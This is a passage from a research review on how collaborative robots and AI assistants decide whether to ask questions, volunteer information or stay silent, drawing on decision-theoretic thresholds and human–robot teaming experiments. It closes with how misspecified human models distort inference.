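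The robot can also get information by watching, and it can compare this with asking. In the earlier example, a person making pancakes would turn to the stove next with probability 0.6, and a person making muffins would do so with probability 0.1. If the person turns to the stove, the probability the robot assigns to pancakes rises to 0.92. If they don't, it falls to 0.47, and the tin becomes the slightly better choice.

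| What the robot does first | Chance of a right fetch | Expected result | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the pan at once | 67% | 5 | 0 |
| Watches one more action | 70% | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 80% of the time | 80% | 7 | 2 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 90% of the time | 90% | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 100% | 10 | 5 |

Watching one more action is worth only 0.5, because this action doesn't separate the recipes well. Asking for a perfect answer is therefore better unless it costs at least 4.5 more than waiting. Other actions are much more informative. Once the person has taken out the paper muffin cases, the robot assigns muffins a probability of 88%, and the value of a perfect answer falls from 5 to about 1.8, so asking may no longer be worth the cost.

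The value of an answer also depends on the stakes. If a wrong fetch were worth −20, fetching the pan on a belief of 2/3 would have an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing, so a perfect answer would be worth 10. An answer is worth less when the robot has a good way to hedge. If it could bring both tools in one slower trip worth 8, a perfect answer would add only 2. This may be why the machine that Lin and colleagues trained to plan over its whole belief gained so little from being told its partner's intention.

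The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure of pancakes will calculate that a perfect answer is worth 0.15 and not ask, although this is when it most needs to. The same rule and the same weakness apply to a language-model assistant with an unclear request.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to office software. His system, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule an appointment. It then chose between doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar with its best guess at the appointment filled in. LookOut started with a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar,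 and could keep learning from the user's actions.

If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of acting is:

p × value of acting when the user wants help + (1 − p) × value of acting when they don't

The values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest expected value. Horvitz notes that asking is usually slightly worse than acting when the user wants help, because it adds a step, and better than acting when they don't. This usually produces two thresholds for p, the probability that the user wants help. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

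Horvitz gives no numbers for the thresholds, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is always worth 0.8. If p is the probability that acting is right, then acting is worth p on average and doing nothing is worth 1 − p, so the system should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. If asking is worth less than 0.5, the system should never ask.

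We can also write the kitchen robot's rule as a threshold. If asking gets a perfect answer but lowers the value of the outcome by 3, the robot should ask whenever it gives the more likely recipe a probability below 0.8. With the original values, it should never do nothing, because even a random choice between the pan and the tin is worth 2.5 on average.

The thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. It should act more readily when the user wants help and is in a hurry. LookOut let users enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Setting them directly is easier, but a fixed threshold can't adjust to how busy the user is.

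Horvitz also studied when to offer help by recording how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. They generally took longer over longer emails, though the increase levelled off. LookOut could use this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading. Waiting could make a question less disruptive without changing its wording or the answer.

Other parts of the design made wrong guesses less disruptive. If the user ignored a question, LookOut eventually withdrew it, but waited longer to do so when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. If it couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. A kitchen robot could do something similar by fetching the whisk, which both recipes need, while it waits to learn more. The paper gives examples of LookOut in use but doesn't test whether people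 worked faster with these thresholds than without them.

### A robot that can ask, inform and command

LookOut mostly had to decide whether to interrupt one person reading email. A robot in a shared workspace also has to keep out of the person's way, and it can send more than one kind of message. Unhelkar and colleagues built a planner called CommPlan for such robots. In their task, a person makes four sandwiches while a robot arm pours four cups of juice. The two can't work at the same place at the same time, so the robot needs to know where the person is going next.

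CommPlan can use three kinds of message. It can ask "Where are you going?" to learn the person's intention, politely command them to make the next sandwich at a particular place, or inform them of the robot's next destination and let them work around it. To make what the robot says about its destination reliable, the planner gets a penalty if the robot doesn't go where it said it would, and a reward if it does.

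A message costs more if the robot has spoken recently:

cost = a × b^(1 − t/h)

Here t is the time since the robot's last message, and h is the length of the period in which another message is especially unwelcome. Unhelkar and colleagues set a to 1, b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. A second message immediately after the first costs 15. The cost falls to about 6.1 after one second and 2.5 after two, then stays at 1 from three seconds onwards.

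If the kitchen robot's values were on the same scale as the formula's costs, the robot could use the formula to decide how long to wait between questions. It could send another message after about 1.2 seconds for an answer that was always right, worth 5, but would have to wait about 2.2 seconds for one that was right 80% of the time, worth 2. Unhelkar and colleagues chose the costs by judgement to suit the scale of the task's rewards, so the formula describes a reasonable pattern but doesn't measure how much interruptions bother people.

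CommPlan also needs to predict how the person will behave. Unhelkar and colleagues recorded three people doing the task without any messages, and used 12 of the recordings to train a model of where people go next and how they move. They added the effects of messages by hand, because it is hard to collect good data on conversations with a robot that doesn't yet have a policy for when to speak. For example, they specified how likely a person is to follow a command. Commands can have an effect only while the person is collecting ingredients.

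Unhelkar and colleagues also assumed that the person answers a question 90% of the time, and that the answer the robot receives is correct in 90% of those cases. They expected errors to come mostly from problems such as misheard speech. With these figures, the kitchen robot's question would be worth 0.9 × 3.5, or about 3.2, compared with 5 for a perfect answer. They used the same figures for everyone, but point out that real people will differ.

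Every 0.3 seconds during the task, CommPlan updates its belief about where the person is going, using their movements and anything they have said. It then searches through possible futures and chooses either a movement or a message. The search adds up the expected time, the risk of a collision and the cost of speaking, so the robot sends a message only when that scores better than its other options. The search uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. This one has about 31 million possible states.

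In one session, the robot predicted that it would get in the person's way and began by asking them to make the next sandwich at location 2. When they went there, it didn't repeat the request. Later it said nothing because it was already fairly sure where the person was going. It once announced the same plan twice unnecessarily.

Unhelkar and colleagues tested CommPlan with 15 people, using candy for the juice and wooden toys for the sandwiches. Each person did the task twice with each of three versions of the robot, which were presented in random order. One version never spoke. Another followed fixed rules. It asked a question when every destination had a probability below 0.35, announced each new activity, gave a command when it expected a conflict and the person was collecting ingredients, and otherwise kept quiet for three seconds after each message.

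| Robot | Average score | Time in seconds | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312.2 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan's score was significantly better than either of the others. The differences in time were not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and neither were the differences in participants' ratings of the robots. The score penalises collisions as well as time, so part of the improvement may have come from safer movement. It doesn't deduct points for messages, but at 1 point each, the 5.4 messages would reduce the score by far less than the 56 points by which CommPlan beat the silent robot. This holds only if the robot spaced its messages out.

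The robot with fixed rules spoke almost as often as CommPlan, but its average score was slightly worse than the silent robot's. This may be because its rule for asking considered only its uncertainty, not whether the answer would change its next move. It may also be because the robot planned its movements as if it couldn't speak, whereas CommPlan planned movements and messages together. Unhelkar and colleagues didn't test a robot that planned its movements with messages in mind but spoke by fixed rules, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also used only one task and a small group of people from one campus, so the experiment is better evidence that careful timing can help than of how much it usually helps.

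Some participants said they would have liked more back-and-forth conversation with the robot. That would make planning harder, because each new sentence adds to the options the robot has to consider. Unhelkar and colleagues already found it harder to set sensible costs as the number of messages grew.

### Planning a movement and a message together

CommPlan chooses either a movement or a message at each step. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a planner that chooses both at each step, with silence as one of the possible messages. It also addresses the reverse of the kitchen robot's problem, in which the machine tries to make its own goal clear to an observer.

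The planner scores each step by a weighted average of two things:

score = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × belief reward

The task reward covers progress towards the goal and the cost of any message. The belief reward is higher when the observer's belief is closer to the truth. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the task matters compared with being understood. The planner can also hide its goal if the designer rewards it for keeping the observer uncertain.

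The planner predicts the observer's beliefs by assuming that the observer applies Bayes' rule to the movement and the message together. The observer interprets movements with the Boltzmann model and expects a true message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time, and otherwise silence. In an example with five goals in a maze, the machine could describe its goal by colour or by shape. With two true and two false messages available, the observer expects "green" with probability 0.2 if the goal is green and 0.05 if it is blue. Hearing "green" therefore multiplies the odds of a green goal over a blue one by four.

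In this maze, the machine's first moves take it away from two of the goals, leaving three that fit its route equally well. It then sends "green", which makes one of the three much less likely, and "square", which makes another much less likely. The machine had to go that way anyway, so it needs messages only for the information its route can't provide.

The observer assumes that messages are unrelated to movements once the goal is known, but the machine chooses its messages according to what its movements have already shown. An observer who accounted for this could learn more from the same message, and could also learn something from silence. Miura and Zilberstein leave this deeper reasoning to later work.

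In a second example, a robot arm sorts rubbish and sometimes drops an item in a bin it didn't intend. If a bottle lands in the general waste, the observer can't tell whether the robot slipped or wrongly believes that bottles belong there. Watching the robot sort more bottles would eventually settle the question, but the robot can instead accept a penalty to send a single message saying which bin it is aiming for, which can be enough to settle it.

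Planning movements and messages together greatly increases the number of options. With nine moves and five messages, counting silence, the planner has 45 combinations at each step. Miura and Zilberstein show that finding the best plan is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even though the observer only watches and listens. To make planning practical, they split each choice in two, for example by picking the message first and then the movement. The search can then drop a bad message early, such as "blue" for a green goal, and spend less time trying it with every move.

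In simulations with 60 mazes and 30 sorting problems, splitting the choices helped most with sorting and rarely did harm. Miura and Zilberstein didn't test the planner with people. Its advantage depends on whether real observers update their beliefs roughly as the model predicts. It also depends on whether they would rather interrupt with a question, which the model doesn't allow.

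## What do experiments find when partners can both watch and talk?

When Unhelkar and colleagues let a robot plan its messages together with its movements, teams scored higher than they did with a silent robot. But in a larger experiment, in which people cooked with a language model, teams did best when neither partner could send messages.

### Cooking burgers with a language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built an online game based on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and race to fill orders. Each participant controlled one chef with the arrow keys, and an AI agent controlled the other. The kitchen was a ring with narrow aisles, so the chefs could block each other. Together they made burgers with lettuce, beef or both, worth 15, 20 and 25 points respectively. A missed order or a wrong burger lost them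 10 points, and beef left too long in the pan caught fire.

The recipes are designed to overlap, so a chef who picks up bread could be making any of the three burgers. A single action therefore reveals little about the chef's plan. Both partners can see everything else, including the orders, the food and each other, so a message can add little except what its sender is planning or wants done.

Some participants could exchange messages with the agent, some could only send them, some could only receive them, and some could do neither. Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the agent. In one version, the language model GPT-4o mini regularly reviewed the game so far and wrote a short summary of the person's habits and plans, such as a preference for urgent orders, and the agent adjusted to it. The other version lacked this component, which Zhang and colleagues call a theory-of-mind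 module. The researchers excluded incomplete or passive play, which left 68 of the 80 participants. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

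Zhang and colleagues report that communication had a statistically significant effect, but it was not large. Silent teams outscored teams with two-way messages by about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger, and scores within each group typically varied by more than that. Teams with two-way messages also averaged 0.77 more failures, such as fires and missed orders, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

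Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one on average, so nearly all the messages must have come from the agent. The two groups that received them had the lowest average scores. Participants said that sending messages interfered with playing and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while they cooked. They mostly watched what it did. Some who did read the messages found them useful because they could skip jobs the agent had claimed. Others noticed that the agent announced one thing and did another, which is a good reason to trust its actions over its messages. None of this explains why people who could send messages but rarely did scored lower than people who couldn't. That difference may be due to chance.

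The module made no significant difference to the score either, though people felt that the agent with the module understood them better. This may not have been a very good test of inference. When Zhang and colleagues paired each version of the agent with a simple programmed partner for ten games, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. They call this improvement significant, but it is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

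We can learn only so much about messages from this experiment. To send one, people had to take a hand off the game controls and click a button with the mouse while orders were running out. They had only 11 buttons, most of which sent "We need" followed by an item. They could ask for a beef burger but apparently couldn't say they were already making one, which the overlapping recipes left unclear.

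Zhang and colleagues scored each person by their best game because people were still learning and a bad early game could distort the average. But messages might help most in early games, before the partners get used to each other, and the best score would hide this. A best score also favours uneven play, since one lucky game is enough for a high score.

Finally, the agent used a small language model from 2024 that was too slow to choose each move. Written rules handled most of the play, and the model decided whether to send a message only every 25 time steps in a 500-step game, or when the person sent one. A faster model might have timed its messages better and followed them with matching actions more often. The experiment is good evidence that a chat box can be a burden in a fast game where both partners see everything, but much weaker evidence about talking in general.

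### When each partner sees only part of the kitchen

*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) also used a version of Overcooked, but put the two chefs in separate rooms. Neither could see the other's progress, but messages could convey it. Hot food cooled while it sat, so the team lost points if one chef finished the burger long before the other had started the chips.

GOMA, short for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, is a method for deciding what an assistant should say. It compares what the person would probably do now with what they would do if they learned a particular fact from the assistant:

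score for sharing a fact = KL(plan with the fact ‖ plan now) − cost of speaking

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a person making muffins would look for the tin in the lower cupboard with probability 0.9 and in the dishwasher with probability 0.1. If the robot told them that the tin was in the dishwasher, these probabilities would swap. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the penalty for speaking is 1, telling them scores about 0.76 and silence scores 0, so the robot should tell them. The location of the frying pan would not change a muffin maker's plan, so mentioning it scores −1 and the robot should stay silent. The robot scores questions in the same way, by how much an answer would change its own plan.

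This divergence resembles the value of information, but it measures how much the plan would change rather than how much the result would improve. If two forks are equally close, telling someone about the second could change their plan without helping them. Ying and colleagues use the divergence because it is hard to estimate directly how much a sentence will help the team.

The experiment covered four recipes, each run ten times with a simulated human partner. The total cost combined the time steps, the messages and the penalty for cold food.

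| How the assistant communicated | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.06 |
| No messages | 65.05 |
| Reported every finished step and regularly asked about progress | 72.0 |

The assistant that sent regular updates did worse than the one that sent none, even though neither partner could see the other's room. With GOMA, the time steps and the penalty for cold food came to 54.61, and the rest of the total corresponds to about 3.5 messages per run. All three assistants used the same planner for their actions, so this comparison isolates the effect of message choice better than the burger experiment does. But the partner was a program, which doesn't get distracted as a person can.

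Ying and colleagues then tested GOMA in a simulated apartment, where a person and an assistant collected objects for jobs such as setting a table. In one scene, the person asks for help, and the GOMA assistant infers that they need two plates and two forks. When it sees the person open the fridge, it tells them the plates are on the coffee table. A second assistant, built on a language model, mostly reported on its own search. A third mentioned objects at random, whether or not the person needed them.

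With a simulated partner, the random messages helped slightly because some were useful by chance. With 12 real people, the messages gave no advantage over silence. Participants stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant messages, so they could have missed any useful ones that followed. GOMA did better than the other assistants with both real and simulated partners, though 12 people is a small sample.

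People also thought that only GOMA understood their goal, although the language-model assistant inferred goals by the same method. The language-model assistant's messages were about its own search, so they gave people no evidence of what it had inferred about their goals. When an assistant says where the plates are, the person also learns that it has inferred they want plates.

### Telling a partner before they ask

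GOMA's assistant offers facts before the person asks for them, which researchers also associate with good human teams. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 13 teams of four people searched nine simulated rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them to a drop zone. Participants could see only the room they were in, and communicated by choosing messages from a menu. The researchers compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest.

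On the two harder tasks, the fast teams volunteered information at a higher rate than the slow teams. Team researchers often call this "implicit coordination", although each remark is an explicit message in the sense used here. On the hardest task, which required six blocks in a fixed colour order, the fast teams also sent more messages about the blocks the team needed next, such as where to find a yellow one. On the easiest task, where every block was blue, the slow teams sent more updates that were irrelevant to the next block, such as "I am in Room A1".

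The result fits GOMA's, but three problems weaken it as evidence. The difference in messages about the next blocks had a p-value of 0.039, which is above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. The rates also appear to be messages per second, so a team that finished sooner would have a higher rate even if it sent the same messages. Finally, the researchers did not assign the teams a way of talking, so good teamwork may have produced both the speed and the helpful messages.

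### Chatting before a game with mixed interests

Messages made the biggest difference in an experiment where the partners' interests partly conflicted. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. In each round, the two players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, and everyone played seven games.

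| When people could chat with the AI | People | Rounds in which the person cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54 | 49% |
| Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| Before every round | 54 | 85% |

People learned from watching the chatbot that it would cooperate, but they learned this sooner when they could also talk to it. Without chat, the chatbot cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, but people didn't know this at first. They could learn from one game to the next how it tended to play, although the chatbot started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games without chat to 52% in the last three. With one chat per game, it was already 79% in the first three.

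Further chats added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because the AI opened cooperatively and rarely broke an agreement, so later chats had little to repair. In a fourth group, people chatted with another person before every round, and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI. That gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

The groups without chat and with human partners played in Birmingham, while both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, so the design can't fully separate the effect of chat from the effect of place. The researchers expect no difference between the two sets of students, and a change of city probably wouldn't explain an increase as large as 35 percentage points.

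In the burger game, both chefs wanted the same orders filled and had to work out who would do what, whereas each player in the prisoner's dilemma had to decide whether to trust the other not to take the 37 points. The prisoner's dilemma players also had separate time to chat, up to three minutes before the first round or two minutes before every round, so unlike the chefs, they didn't have to read messages while playing.

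### Telling a person what to do, or why

Even when partners share a task, the wording of a message can decide whether it works. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The table could go out either way round, but the robot's sensors could detect the exit properly only if the robot faced the door. If the person began turning the table the other way, the robot could try to get the person to give in by continuing to turn it the better way, or it could speak.

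The planner estimates two traits separately. Adaptability is the probability that a person switches to the robot's way of doing the task after seeing the robot act on it. Compliance is the probability that they switch after the robot asks them to. A person may resist when the robot pushes the table but still agree when it says "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Each time the person switches or refuses, the robot updates its estimate of the relevant trait, then decides whether to act or speak next. The robot can also switch to the person's way. In pilot studies, several people wanted to do the task their own way and lost trust in a robot that never adapted.

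In an online experiment, all participants switched to the better way when the robot could give such commands, compared with 60% when it could only act. Ratings of trust were similar in the two groups. A third version of the robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", but this did not have a similar effect because participants doubted it.

The robot's sentence gave a reason without any evidence for it. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on cars, in which drivers preferred messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them. A driver can see the obstacle, but the person carrying the table couldn't check what the robot claimed to know. Perhaps a sentence about the robot's sensors would have been more convincing. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured whether people went along with the robot, which is useful only if the robot is right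 about the better way, because a command works just as well when the robot is wrong.

### How a message changes the meaning of silence

A robot that reveals its belief about the person's goal also changes how the person behaves, so it should interpret that behaviour differently. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied this with a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot infers which object the person wants and takes over part of the movement. If it doesn't reveal its guess, a person who wants the fork can't easily tell whether the arm is heading for the fork or the spoon beside it, so they may keep steering to be safe.

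In the first two studies by Hoegerman and colleagues, with 25 people online and 10 in person, a screen showed the robot's belief as percentages in half of the trials. In those trials, people were more willing to let the robot continue by itself and used the joystick less. The researchers conclude that people let go when the robot is right and intervene when it is wrong. The statistics for these studies concern the overall amount of input, so they support the first half of this conclusion more directly than the second.

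They then changed the robot's human model. Without a screen, the model gives each joystick movement this cost:

cost = change in distance to the goal + effort

With a screen, it becomes:

cost = change in distance to the goal + (robot's displayed belief in that goal) × effort

As in the Boltzmann model, the person is more likely to choose an action with a lower cost. If the screen shows that the robot is nearly sure of the right goal, helping it further is hardly worth the effort. If the robot gives the right goal a low probability, the effort matters little and the person should push.

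Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person wants the fork, and the spoon is in the opposite direction. The person can push one unit towards either object or leave the joystick alone, and β is 1. With the full Boltzmann formula, the robot's belief in the fork changes as follows:

| What the person does | Belief in the fork, no screen | Belief in the fork, with a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes towards the spoon | 55% | 48% |
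| Leaves the joystick alone | 90% | 94% |

Without the screen, this model makes a person equally likely to do nothing whether they want the fork or the spoon, so doing nothing isn't evidence for either goal. With the screen, a person who wanted the spoon would probably have objected, so silence makes the fork more likely. A push towards the spoon is also stronger evidence with the screen, because the person made it after seeing what the robot believed.

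Hoegerman and colleagues' robot uses a simpler update that omits the sum over the other available actions, so its belief does not change when the person leaves the joystick untouched. A separate rule gradually gives the robot more control while the person does nothing, which has a similar practical effect.

In a final study, 12 people used the arm for three kitchen tasks, such as bringing a fork or a spoon to a plate. They used the joystick less and gave higher ratings with a robot that both displayed its belief on a screen and used the new human model than with a standard robot, with or without the screen. So the screen alone did not account for the whole benefit, at least in this small group.

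The new human model works only if the person has seen the screen. If someone is looking at their plate, the robot can learn no more from their silence than it could without the display. Participants in the burger game often found the agent's messages hard to follow, so with a similar display, the agent could have mistaken distraction for agreement. This is conjecture, because Hoegerman and colleagues didn't test people who were busy with something else.

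### Interpreting words and actions together

People often speak and act at the same time, and each can clear up what the other leaves open. GOMA infers the person's goal with a method from *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, which extends inverse planning to words:

P(goal | action, words) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

In the pancake kitchen, seeing the person fetch milk raised the odds of pancakes to 2:1. Suppose they now say "Can you get the heat going?", which could mean the stove or the oven. If a pancake maker would say this with probability 0.03 and a muffin maker with probability 0.02, the odds rise to 3:1, or a 75% chance of pancakes. Writing down such probabilities for every possible sentence is hard, so the method uses the probability that a language model, GPT-3, would produce those words given the goal.

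The formula treats words and actions as independent evidence given the goal, as does the observer in Miura and Zilberstein's planner. This is only roughly true of real speakers.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* compared its method's inferences with those of people who watched a team on a grid and judged the team's goal. The two sets of inferences had a correlation of 0.96. The method inferred goals faster and with more certainty from actions and instructions together than from actions alone. This is the most direct evidence here that words add to what an observer can learn from behaviour, though more certain inferences are not always more accurate.

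*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether language models and people can fill the gaps in an instruction by watching the speaker move. A simulated person wants one of several gems behind locked doors, and a helper has to bring the keys. In one scene, the person walks up to a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" This route leads to a gem that is also behind a yellow door, so the helper should bring both the red and yellow keys.

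The experiment used 20 scenes, 8 with clear instructions and 12 with incomplete or ambiguous ones. The researchers asked 52 students to play the helper in 10 scenes each, and gave all 20 to the language models.

| Helper | Identified the goal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with seven worked examples and extra rules | 85% |
| People | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with seven worked examples and extra rules | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with roughly the same information as people | 60% |
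| GPT-4o, with roughly the same information as people | 50% |

GPT-4o beat people by about one scene in 20, but it needed much more help than they had. With roughly the same information, it did far worse. The models are also fairly old now, so the table is more useful as a measure of how hard the task is.

Even people found some scenes hard. In one, the speaker asks for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. There are two red keys, and one is locked behind a blue door. The helper should fetch the red key that is within reach while the speaker gets the blue one. Only 56% of people identified the goal. Asking "Which one?" might have avoided the problem, but the task didn't allow questions. Saad and colleagues also don't report how well helpers did with the words or the movements alone, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed.

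The cooking robot from Ghose and colleagues also combines words and actions, can ask the user questions, and isn't limited to a fixed list of dishes. It plans several steps ahead, chooses a helpful action, and plans again after the user's next move. It decides whether a question is worth the interruption by calculating the expected information gain, which is the expected drop in its uncertainty about the goal. In cooking tasks, its predictions were more stable than those of the comparison methods, and it made significantly fewer mistakes.

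Information gain is a less demanding test than the value of information, because an answer can be informative without changing what the robot does next. Stable predictions are still useful in a kitchen, because a robot whose prediction of the dish keeps changing will keep fetching the wrong things.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every way, so only a comparison within one experiment can show that a particular condition mattered.

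| Possible explanation | Did an experiment vary it? |
|---|---|
| Whether messages are relevant to the partner's plan | Yes: GOMA, in simulation and with 12 people |
| Whether the robot makes a request or describes its own state | Yes: Nikolaidis and colleagues, online |
| Whether the robot interprets silence in light of what it has displayed | Yes: Hoegerman and colleagues, with 12 people |
| How much each partner can see | No |
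| How hard it is to send or read a message during the task | No |
| Whether the partners' interests conflict | No |

The best-supported explanation is that talking helps when the messages are relevant. GOMA and the assistant that gave regular updates worked in the same two rooms with the same partner, but GOMA did better than a silent assistant and the other did worse. Being able to talk therefore isn't enough, even when each partner knows things the other can't see.

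What partners can see is still probably part of the explanation. Pynadath and Tambe's analysis gives a theoretical reason to expect messages to matter most when each partner has a different part of the information, and the burger kitchen hid only plans. But the people in that experiment also had to click while cooking, and GOMA's simulated partner didn't, so either difference could have produced the result. Participants complained about the clicking, which supports the second explanation, though people are not always right about what slowed them down.

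The prisoner's dilemma differs from the cooking task in too many ways to show whether talking would help there. Its players had time set aside to talk, could write whatever they liked, and had a reason to distrust each other. Perhaps one conversation before the cooking starts would also help two strangers who already share a goal, for example by letting them agree that one of them will handle the beef.

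The burger kitchen would be a good place to test these ideas. Researchers could put a wall across it for half the teams, let half of each group speak instead of clicking, and give some teams a minute to talk before the first order. They should also report the results of every game, because a message that saves the first burger may not change the best score.

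## What happens when the inference is wrong?

A robot with a wrong model of its human partner will sometimes fetch the wrong tool, and the person will probably notice. The wrong model can also cause the robot to treat a useful question as unnecessary. This error is harder to notice because the person never finds out that asking would have been worthwhile.

### How a wrong model suppresses the question that would correct it

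In the kitchen, the robot's human model assigns probability 0.8 to a person fetching milk for pancakes and 0.4 for muffins. Suppose the model is wrong, and people fetch milk with probability 0.6 for either recipe. Seeing the person fetch milk should then leave the robot's belief in pancakes at 1/2, but the robot raises it to 2/3.

As before, the right tool is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 6 and always gets a correct answer. The robot should then ask only if that answer is worth more than 6.

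| | By the robot's belief of 2/3 | By the correct belief of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of fetching the pan at once | 5 | 2.5 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 5 | 7.5 |
| Expected result of asking, after the cost of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Better choice | Fetch the pan | Ask |

The robot fetches the pan and loses 1.5 points on average, though it calculates a gain of 1. The error changes its decision only when the penalty for asking a question is between 5 and 7.5 points. If the penalty were lower, the robot would ask despite its wrong model, and the answer would correct the error.

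Watching for longer makes the error worse. If the robot sees the person fetch milk three times and treats each as separate evidence, its odds of pancakes rise to 8:1. It then values a perfect answer at less than 1.7, although the real value is still 7.5. A robot with a wrong model can become almost certain from uninformative behaviour that would leave it undecided, however long it watched, if its model were correct.

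A robot that makes the opposite mistake, reading too little into what it sees, will ask too many questions. This is annoying, but the answers could improve its model, and an overconfident robot collects fewer of them.

According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), earlier research examined robots that were wrong about which goals a person might have, how the person thinks the world works, or how far the person is trying to teach. The paper adds a robot that is wrong about which options the person has. For example, someone making muffins who would normally fetch butter may fetch milk because the butter ran out yesterday. A robot that thinks there is still butter will wrongly take this as evidence that the person prefers milk to butter.

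### How much a small error matters

No human model is exactly right, so designers need to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong inference or a useless one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both are possible. They study a machine that picks whichever reward function makes the observed actions most likely under its human model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people actually act and how the model predicts they will act. For the milk, this divergence is about 0.10 for pancake makers and 0.08 for muffin makers.

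Hong and colleagues' first result is discouraging, and it applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. They prove that for any set of observed actions and any human model, there could be a person whom the model describes almost perfectly, in every situation and for every possible reward, but whose reward the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

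For example, suppose that people who like very pale pancakes have a habit of turning the dial to exactly 7.031, and nobody else does. The habit covers such a narrow range that even they rarely act on it, so a model that omits it is still nearly right about them. But if 7.031 is the only setting a robot using this model observes, the robot will treat it as an ordinary high heat and infer that the person likes dark pancakes. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the machine happens to observe.

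Their second result is more hopeful:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

The result requires both the real behaviour and the model to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem that violates it. They warn that someone who relies on the result when the condition fails could unknowingly make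 a catastrophically bad inference.

The number c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. When people would act almost the same way whatever they wanted, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. The result also assumes that the data fit only one reward, so it doesn't cover the ambiguity that remains even when the model is correct.

Hong and colleagues work out the limit on the divergence for particular biases. When a person misjudges what their actions will lead to, the limit is proportional to the misjudgment, but the multiplier can be very large. With five possible actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1,000. An error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs could then mean a divergence of up to 10, so the limit guarantees very little.

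Their experiments went better than these limits would suggest. In one, the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad in the game Lunar Lander by watching ten people fly. The pilots tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were experts might conclude that they were aiming for a spot nearer the middle. The error in the inferred position fell as the human model was made more like the real pilots, and the researchers saw no case in which a small error in the model ruined the inference.

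This was an unusually easy way to improve a model, though. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten people, treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour, and blended more and more of it into the machine's model. A designer who already had such a program would not need to guess how people behave. The reward was also a single number, whereas a cook's preferences would take many numbers to describe.

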